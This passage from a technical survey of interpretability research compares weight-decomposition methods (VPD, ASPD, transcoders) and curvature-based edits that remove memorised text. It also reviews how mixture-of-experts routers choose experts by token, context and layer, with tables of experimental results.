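The best-known alternative, the transcoder, describes activations rather than weights. Researchers train a transcoder to give the same output as an MLP layer so that it can replace the layer. It has many more units than the layer has neurons, but only a few are active at a time. These units, called latents, are usually easier to interpret than neurons. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent can also write to later layers.

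Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing work used cross-layer transcoders to build attribution graphs. Each graph shows which latents were active on one prompt and how strongly each one influenced the others on the way to the output. Bushnaq and colleagues drew the same kind of graph for "princess", using subcomponents instead of latents. They calculated the strength of each link by multiplying the source's activation, its causal importance, and the slope of the target's activation with respect to the source's. For example, an activation of 4, an importance of 1 and a slope of 0.5 give a strength of 2.

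These strengths rely on slopes, so they can miss large effects, for example when an attention head already gives almost all its attention to one token. An attribution graph also can't produce the model's output by itself. It shows how much one part influenced another on a given prompt, but not the function that connects them.

Subcomponents add up to the model's own weights and use its nonlinear functions, so any selection of them is a set of weights that the model's architecture could have had. A transcoder has a different architecture and could reach the right output by a method that the model doesn't use.

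In the main comparison, the researchers replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured how much the loss rose. For a given number of active parts, the loss rose less with VPD than with either kind of transcoder. This held whether they counted active parts per matrix, active parts per MLP layer, or active weights.

But the comparison favours VPD, because VPD is trained to preserve the model's final output, while standard transcoders are trained to match each layer's output. When the researchers retrained the transcoders on the final output, the best of them raised the loss by 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD. These transcoders had been trained on hidden states from the original model. When they were given hidden states that already contained the other transcoders' errors, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5. Transcoders trained on states with these errors did badly on the original states,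 while VPD gave similar results on both. The retrained transcoders had apparently learned to compensate for a particular pattern of errors, which lowers the loss without describing the model better.

Results on consistency are also mixed. Doubling or quadrupling the number of available subcomponents hardly changed how many VPD used, while transcoders used nearly every latent available and often split one feature into several. In a small per-layer transcoder, 57% of latents had more than one close match in a larger one, compared with 2.7% of VPD's subcomponents.

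However, repeating VPD from a different random starting point gave rather different pieces. The best match in another run had an average cosine similarity of 0.52 for read directions and 0.48 for write directions, compared with 0.81 for standard per-layer transcoders. If several decompositions describe the model equally well, it may not make sense to ask which single piece of a matrix holds a fact.

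### Tying weight pieces to features in a larger model

VPD's four-layer model is far smaller than the models people use. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao and colleagues tried to reach larger ones with Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), which they published in September 2026. They pair every piece of a weight matrix with one feature of the residual stream. An encoder, much like the one in a sparse autoencoder, decides which features are present at a token. A piece is switched on exactly when its feature is present, so the reconstructed output of the matrix is

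ŷ = Σ_c g_c (v_c·x)u_c

where g_c is now either 0 or 1. Training makes the active features reproduce the residual stream and the active pieces reproduce the output of the matrix itself. The learning signal therefore doesn't have to travel through all the later layers, as it does in VPD. For matrices in the MLP layers, each piece goes with a feature that the layer can read. For the matrix that produces an attention layer's output, it goes with a feature present after the layer has written to the residual stream.

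The drawback is that g_c no longer measures causal importance. It instead indicates that a feature is present, which is closer to detecting a match than to measuring an effect on the answer.

The test on Qwen-3-8B covered one matrix, the attention output matrix of layer 17, split into 36,864 pieces, with an average of 32 active per token. A language model was given five texts, four that activated one piece and one that activated a different piece, and had to pick the odd one out. It was right 57% of the time for ASPD and 22% for VPD, compared with 20% for random guessing.

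For the editing tests, Cao and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the output of the matrix, so that ASPD's own features wouldn't influence the result. They chose one or more target features, estimated which pieces affected them most, and subtracted those pieces from the weight matrix. Then they measured the targets' share of the total change in all features, and divided it by the share they got from subtracting the same number of randomly chosen pieces. They ran the same tests on a transcoder, whose latents can serve as pieces of a matrix because each also reads along one direction and writes along one.

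| Method | One target: share of change | One target: relative to random | Several targets: share of change | Several targets: relative to random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 5.3% | 6.7 times | 4.4% | 11.1 times |
| Transcoder | 5.0% | 2.5 times | 3.9% | 2.0 times |
| VPD | 2.0% | 0.9 times | 1.7% | 0.8 times |

ASPD's edits are far more selective than random ones, but about 95% of the change still falls on tens of thousands of non-target features. The transcoder's edits put almost the same share on the targets as ASPD's do, so ASPD's higher ratio seems to come mostly from random deletions being less selective in ASPD, rather than from more precise edits.

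The measurement also covers only tokens where a target feature was active. Subtracting a piece from the matrix changes the output wherever the hidden state has a component along v_c, including at tokens where the encoder would have switched the piece off. The test doesn't count damage at those tokens. The test also didn't check whether the edited model had lost a fact or changed an answer.

VPD's poor results may be partly due to its settings. Cao and colleagues trained their own version, and Bushnaq and colleagues warn that several settings need extensive tuning for each new model. But a version that automatically adjusted how strongly training favours few active pieces did no better, so tuning that one setting is unlikely to fix the poor results.

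ASPD can also connect pieces in different matrices by checking whether one writes in the direction that another reads. In a decomposition of all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, a piece in layer 7 read features for NBC, Fox and similar organisations. It interacted most strongly with a piece in the next matrix that wrote features for news in general. This link may show how weights turn one kind of information into another. However, it is a score based on how the pieces align and when they are active, and no reported edit tested it.

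### Curvature and memorised text

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) sorts weights by the kind of knowledge they support, which neither of the methods above does. It does this by measuring curvature, or how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction.

Earlier work had linked memorised texts to high curvature, because a small change in the weights can make a model lose a passage it has learned word for word. The pattern reverses when curvature is averaged over many texts. Suppose one direction in the weights has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 texts, while another has a curvature of 100 for a single memorised text and 0 for the rest. Their averages are 1 and 0.1. Directions that matter only for individual texts therefore rank at the bottom, below those that many texts share.

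To estimate these averages, the researchers ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo-2 7B and recorded two things at each MLP matrix, the incoming hidden states and the gradients at its output. They found the main directions v_j of the hidden states and u_i of the gradients, with strengths μ_j and λ_i. Each pair gives a rank-one piece of the matrix,

(u_i^T W v_j) u_i v_j^T

with an estimated curvature of λ_i μ_j. These pieces add up exactly to W. Unlike VPD's subcomponents, they read from mutually perpendicular directions, so they can't separate features in superposition.

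The researchers then edited two MLP matrices in each of layers 23 to 25, keeping the highest-curvature pieces that together made up 60% of the total and deleting the rest. The edit reduced the share of memorised training passages that the model could complete word for word from 99.9% to 3.4%. On a separate set of famous quotations, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. An earlier method, which learns from examples of the text to be forgotten, left the model able to complete 60% of the quotations.

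Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Task | Accuracy after the edit, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95% to 106% |
| Factual questions with a source text in the prompt | 93% to 99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74% to 86% |
| Arithmetic | 66% to 74% |
| Word-for-word recitation | 3% to 16% |

Deleting the pieces affected the model when it answered factual questions from memory, but hardly mattered when it answered them from a supplied text. This agrees with the patching experiment, in which recalling "Physics" and copying "Literature" used different directions in the hidden states, and it extends the distinction to the weights.

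Deleting the pieces hurt arithmetic even more, so they are not necessarily a store of facts. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original model but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic and factual recall both rely on narrowly used directions, whether or not the model has memorised the problem. The separation between memorised and other text is also a matter of degree. At the input to the MLP in layer 22, memorised text activated the bottom half of the directions only 23% more strongly than other text did.

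The edit also did some general damage, raising perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8. Ranking the pieces doesn't require labelled examples of memorised text, but the researchers used memorised passages to choose which layers to edit. Curvature may not be essential, since a simpler edit that ranked pieces by singular value reduced recitation to 3.0% of the training passages and 17.5% of the quotations, with about the same perplexity.

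Accuracy on factual relations that are common in training text, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points, while accuracy on the heads of companies fell by 78%. The ranking of how common the relations are is approximate because it uses data from an older OLMo model. One explanation for the difference is that common facts use weights that many other texts also need, while rarer facts depend on weights that little else uses. But tracing usually finds that models load facts about a subject well before the edited layers, so the rare facts may still reach the residual stream and then fail to affect the answer.

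## Expert routing in mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models replace a single MLP layer with many separate ones, called experts, and a component called the router picks a few of them for each token. The other experts do no computation at that token, so their weights have exactly zero effect on the layer's output there. Anyone who runs the model can record the router's picks, which partly show which weights a prompt uses. In most language models, researchers have to estimate this, and the estimate depends on a threshold or on a second network's predictions.

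The experts that the router chooses among hold most of the model's weights. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the router in Qwen3-30B-A3B picks 8 of 128 experts per layer, and that only 3.3 billion of the model's 30.5 billion weights are active for each token. But a record of the router's choices leaves out the attention heads, which run for every token, and treats each expert as a single block.

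### The routing rule

The router has one learned vector r_i for each expert. It computes a score for every expert from the hidden state x,

s_i = r_i·x

and keeps the k experts with the highest scores. (Some models add a bias to each score.) Softmax turns the k remaining scores into shares g_i that sum to 1, and the layer's output is

y = Σ_i g_i E_i(x)

where E_i(x) is the output of expert i and the sum runs over the chosen experts. Some models apply softmax to all the scores first and then choose.

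The key-matching claim is therefore true of routing by construction, with r_i as the key and a whole network in place of the value vector. Unlike a neuron in an ordinary MLP layer, an expert with a high score stays inactive if k other experts score higher.

Two similar hidden states can go to entirely different experts. The next table uses four experts, k = 2, and three hidden states. States A = (3, 1, 0) and B = (3, 0, 1), from the earlier example, have a cosine similarity of 0.9. State C = (0, 1, 0) has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with A.

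| Expert | Router vector | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 1, −1) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, −1, 1) | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The router sends A to experts 1 and 2, with shares of 0.73 and 0.27, and B to experts 3 and 4. C goes to the same experts as A. As in the earlier example, the large first coordinate has no effect. It still would not affect the choice if all four router vectors had a 5 as their first coordinate, because that would raise every score by the same amount.

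If two hidden states are close enough, however, their scores must be close too. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) prove in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that the distance between two sets of scores is at most the distance between the hidden states times a constant that depends on the router (about 2.8 in the example). They also compared pairs of tokens in the middle layers of five models. Nearby hidden states always had similar scores, but distant ones sometimes did too. This supports the hidden-state-similarity claim for the choice of experts, but only in one direction, because tokens can share experts without having similar hidden states.

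### Early searches for topic experts

Despite their name, the experts in Mixtral 8x7B show little sign of specializing by subject. The model's router picks two of eight experts per layer for each token. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, counted how often the router chose each expert for different kinds of text at layers 0, 15 and 31. The counts were very similar for physics and mathematics papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers, and differed slightly for a set of synthetic mathematics problems.

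Routing did follow the form of the text in some ways. The indentation in computer code always went to the same experts, particularly in the first and last layers. Consecutive tokens also shared experts more often than chance in the middle of the model. At layer 15, they had the same top expert in 24% to 28% of cases, compared with 12.5% by chance and about 14% at layer 0. Neighbouring tokens are usually different words, so the higher rate at layer 15 probably comes from their shared context.

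*OpenMoE* (2024) concluded that the router in a family of models with 32 experts per layer chooses experts based on a token's identity, regardless of context. The token "an" went to the same few experts whether it was a word, as in "an apple", or the start of "another". One expert received "have", "has" and "had", and another received "can", "will" and "would". One expert appeared to specialize in code and mathematics because it received tokens that are common there, such as the equals sign. These routing patterns formed very early in training and hardly changed afterward.

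This is the best evidence from routing for the input-similarity claim, since a token has the same input embedding in every context. But the plots show only where a token usually goes, so they can hide smaller shifts between contexts. Some of the tokens are also a weak test. For example, "ed" marks the past tense in both "preferred" and "led", so a router that responded to grammar would also route it the same way in both. *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models* (Antoine, Bechet and Langlais, 2025) found that experts in six models specialised by part of speech.

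### The same word in different contexts

A better test keeps the word and changes its meaning. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, took 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "carry" in a sentence about camping gear and in one about sound carrying over water. They asked six models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, to define the word as each sentence used it. They scored the overlap in experts as

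(o − k²/N) / (k − k²/N)

where o is the number of shared experts, N is the total number, and k²/N is the overlap that chance would produce. DeepSeek-R1 picks 8 of 256 experts, so chance gives 0.25 shared experts, and five shared experts would score 0.61.

In every model, the overlap was higher when the word had the same sense in both sentences. The difference was largest in the middle layers. It was highly statistically significant but averaged only a few hundredths. The request for a definition may also have drawn more attention to meaning than ordinary text would.

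Olson and colleagues also changed one word while keeping the rest of the sentence the same. In one test sentence, they replaced "glorious" with either "splendid", a synonym, or "notable", which has a different meaning. Averaged over all the sentences, synonyms preserved more of the experts than words with different meanings did. That result fits both claims, because synonyms may have similar input embeddings as well as similar hidden states.

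Single examples show larger effects. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that, in an experimental model with 8,192 experts, routing for "bank" in "muddy river bank" and in "The central bank" overlapped by only 14% in an early step. Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b the word "apple" in an everyday text and in a programming text. The model selected mostly the same experts for both in the first layer, but its selections diverged in later layers.

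Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, measured the effect of depth most closely. They had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which picks 8 of 256 experts, write 851 versions of a sorting function from one prompt. Then they aligned pairs of versions and compared the experts at matching positions. The overlap is the number of shared experts divided by the number that either position used, and chance would give 0.016. These are the results for pairs of programs that differed in more than comments and spacing:

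| Layer | Same token | Different tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.709 | 0.101 |
| 8 | 0.495 | 0.190 |
| 14 | 0.485 | 0.223 |
| 20 | 0.437 | 0.194 |
| 34 | 0.483 | 0.156 |
| 38 | 0.401 | 0.118 |

An overlap of 0.709 means that two sets of eight experts have between six and seven in common, and 0.223 means that they have about three. From layer 0 to layer 14, the token's identity matters less and different tokens share more experts, but the same token still produces a much higher overlap than different tokens do at every layer.

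Some of the overlap between different tokens may come from frequently used experts rather than shared context. One expert at layer 14 was active at 67% of all positions, so two positions picked at random would both use it about 45% of the time. The chance figure of 0.016 assumes all experts are used equally often, so it understates the overlap expected by chance.

The high overlap for the same token could also reflect either the token itself or its role, because a token tends to play the same role throughout a set of sorting functions. In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) separated these two explanations for the colon by tracing 500 colons through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B and recording the top expert in each layer. Colons in Python type annotations, colons that introduce something and colons in clock times followed visibly different paths.

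Ye and colleagues also split the hidden state into a part that affects the router's scores (the visible part) and a part that doesn't (the invisible part). A router with 32 experts computes only 32 inner products, so it can respond to at most 32 directions. In every layer of six models, information about a token's language, identity and position was mainly in the invisible part. The visible part held almost none of it in the middle layers and somewhat more in the earliest and final ones. The visible part is much smaller, so it would be expected to hold less of almost any information, but size doesn't as easily explain another result. When they grouped tokens by the visible part across layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b, ten tokens from one group included 4.3 different ones on average, compared with 1.1 when they grouped by the invisible part. Tokens that followed the same path through these layers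 included "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning.

Layer depth therefore explains most of the apparent conflict in the evidence. In the first layer, the hidden state is close to the input embedding, so routing depends mainly on the token, as the input-similarity claim predicts. In the middle layers, the same token can go to different experts when its meaning or function changes, which supports selection by context. The exception is *OpenMoE*, which found no significant differences between layers. Wang and colleagues suspect that its models had too little training. None of these experiments compared paraphrases of a factual question, so it is unknown whether two wordings of the question about France's capital activate the same experts.

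### Many functions in one expert

Even if two prompts use the same expert, they may use different parts of it. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) looked for the 20 sparse-autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would pick each expert. They had a language model describe the features and sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert had only one topic, its 20 features would all be in one group, while 20 random features would cover about 16.6 groups. Experts covered an average of 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE-1B-7B. The procedure may exaggerate the variety somewhat, because it assigned each feature to at most one expert, so experts with the same topic had to split its features.

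In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) describe simpler experts, most of which perform one narrow task, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. They had a language model label each expert from 20 texts. In a separate run, the model could usually tell from the label which new texts had activated the expert. Because an expert that the router picks may still output almost nothing, Herbst and colleagues chose the texts where the expert added the longest vector to the residual stream. Their labels therefore describe an expert's strongest effects, while the features in *RouterInterp* cover the varied occasions on which the router picks it.

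Router training also makes experts less likely to specialise by topic. Left alone, a router tends to send nearly everything to a few experts, so developers usually add a load-balancing term to the training loss to penalise uneven use. Lasy and colleagues point out that a small batch of training text covers few topics, so the router has to spread each topic across many experts to use them all evenly on that batch.

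Wang and colleagues show in a simplified model that load balancing also trains the router to ignore any direction that all hidden states share, like the first coordinate in the example. They saw this in gpt-oss-20b but not in two models trained without a load-balancing term. The choice of expert thus depends partly on the need to spread tokens across experts, and the absence of an expert for a topic doesn't mean that the hidden states lack information about it.

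### Switching experts off

A model can choose an expert that has no effect on the output, just as a hidden state can strongly match a smaller piece of the weights without affecting the output. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested how much the chosen experts matter by setting their outputs to zero at single tokens of Wikipedia text. In OLMoE, which picks 8 of 64 experts, they removed the seven with the largest shares in one layer at a time. At the five layers they tested between 0 and 9, this raised the average loss by less than 0.083. A rise of 0.083 lowers the probability of the correct token by about 8% on a typical prediction. In the last layer, the loss rose by 0.431, which lowers that probability by about 35%.

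Routing statistics also did not reliably identify the most important experts. For three models, Engmann and colleagues ranked the active experts at a token by measures such as how often the router picks each one overall, then compared the effects of removing the highest- and lowest-ranked experts. None of the 60 combinations of measure, layer and model gave a reliable difference. An expert's share at the token itself predicted its importance only in OLMoE's last layer, and weakly. However, these results are averages over ordinary text, and an expert essential for a few rare facts would hardly affect them.

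Experts can also become important only after the model has processed the prompt. In the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, an exam question and a passage about Wimbledon activated almost the same experts during prompt processing. When Wang and colleagues kept only the 12 most-used of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, the loss rose by less than 10% on prompts but substantially on text that included the model's own answers. They suspect that the last layers are already preparing the standard opening of a reply, which is the same for unrelated prompts. Recording experts only during the prompt could therefore miss those that help produce the answer.

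### Forcing a different route

Yoon and colleagues left the weights and the text unchanged and replaced the router's choice at one token with 32 other sets of the same size. They used correct solutions to mathematics problems and measured the probability of the token that came next in the solution. These are the results for the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, grouped by the average probability under the alternative routes:

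| Average probability under other routes | Share of tokens | Router's choice was best | Probability with router's choice | Probability with best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 78.7% | 51.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 50% to 90% | 14.3% | 1.5% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
| Up to 50% | 6.9% | 0.8% | 40.2% | 60.6% |

Changing which experts process a token has little effect for most tokens, but for the hardest ones it can raise the probability of the right continuation by 20 percentage points. The same pattern appeared in gpt-oss-20b, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and OLMoE.

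The gap overstates how badly the router chooses, because even the best of 33 random routes would look good. On the hardest tokens, the router's choice was among the ten best 36.7% of the time, slightly more than the 30.3% expected by chance. It was rarely the best, but no worse than a typical alternative.

Yoon and colleagues trace the problem to training. The loss depends only on the experts that ran, so the router gets no information about whether others would have done better on that token. Load balancing makes the router try more experts overall, but it doesn't compare routes for a given token. When they retrained only the last layer's router, using comparisons between routes, the success rates of Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics changed. The retraining affected less than 0.001% of the weights and none of the experts. At least some of the errors on hard tokens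 therefore seem to come from the choice of experts rather than from the experts' abilities.
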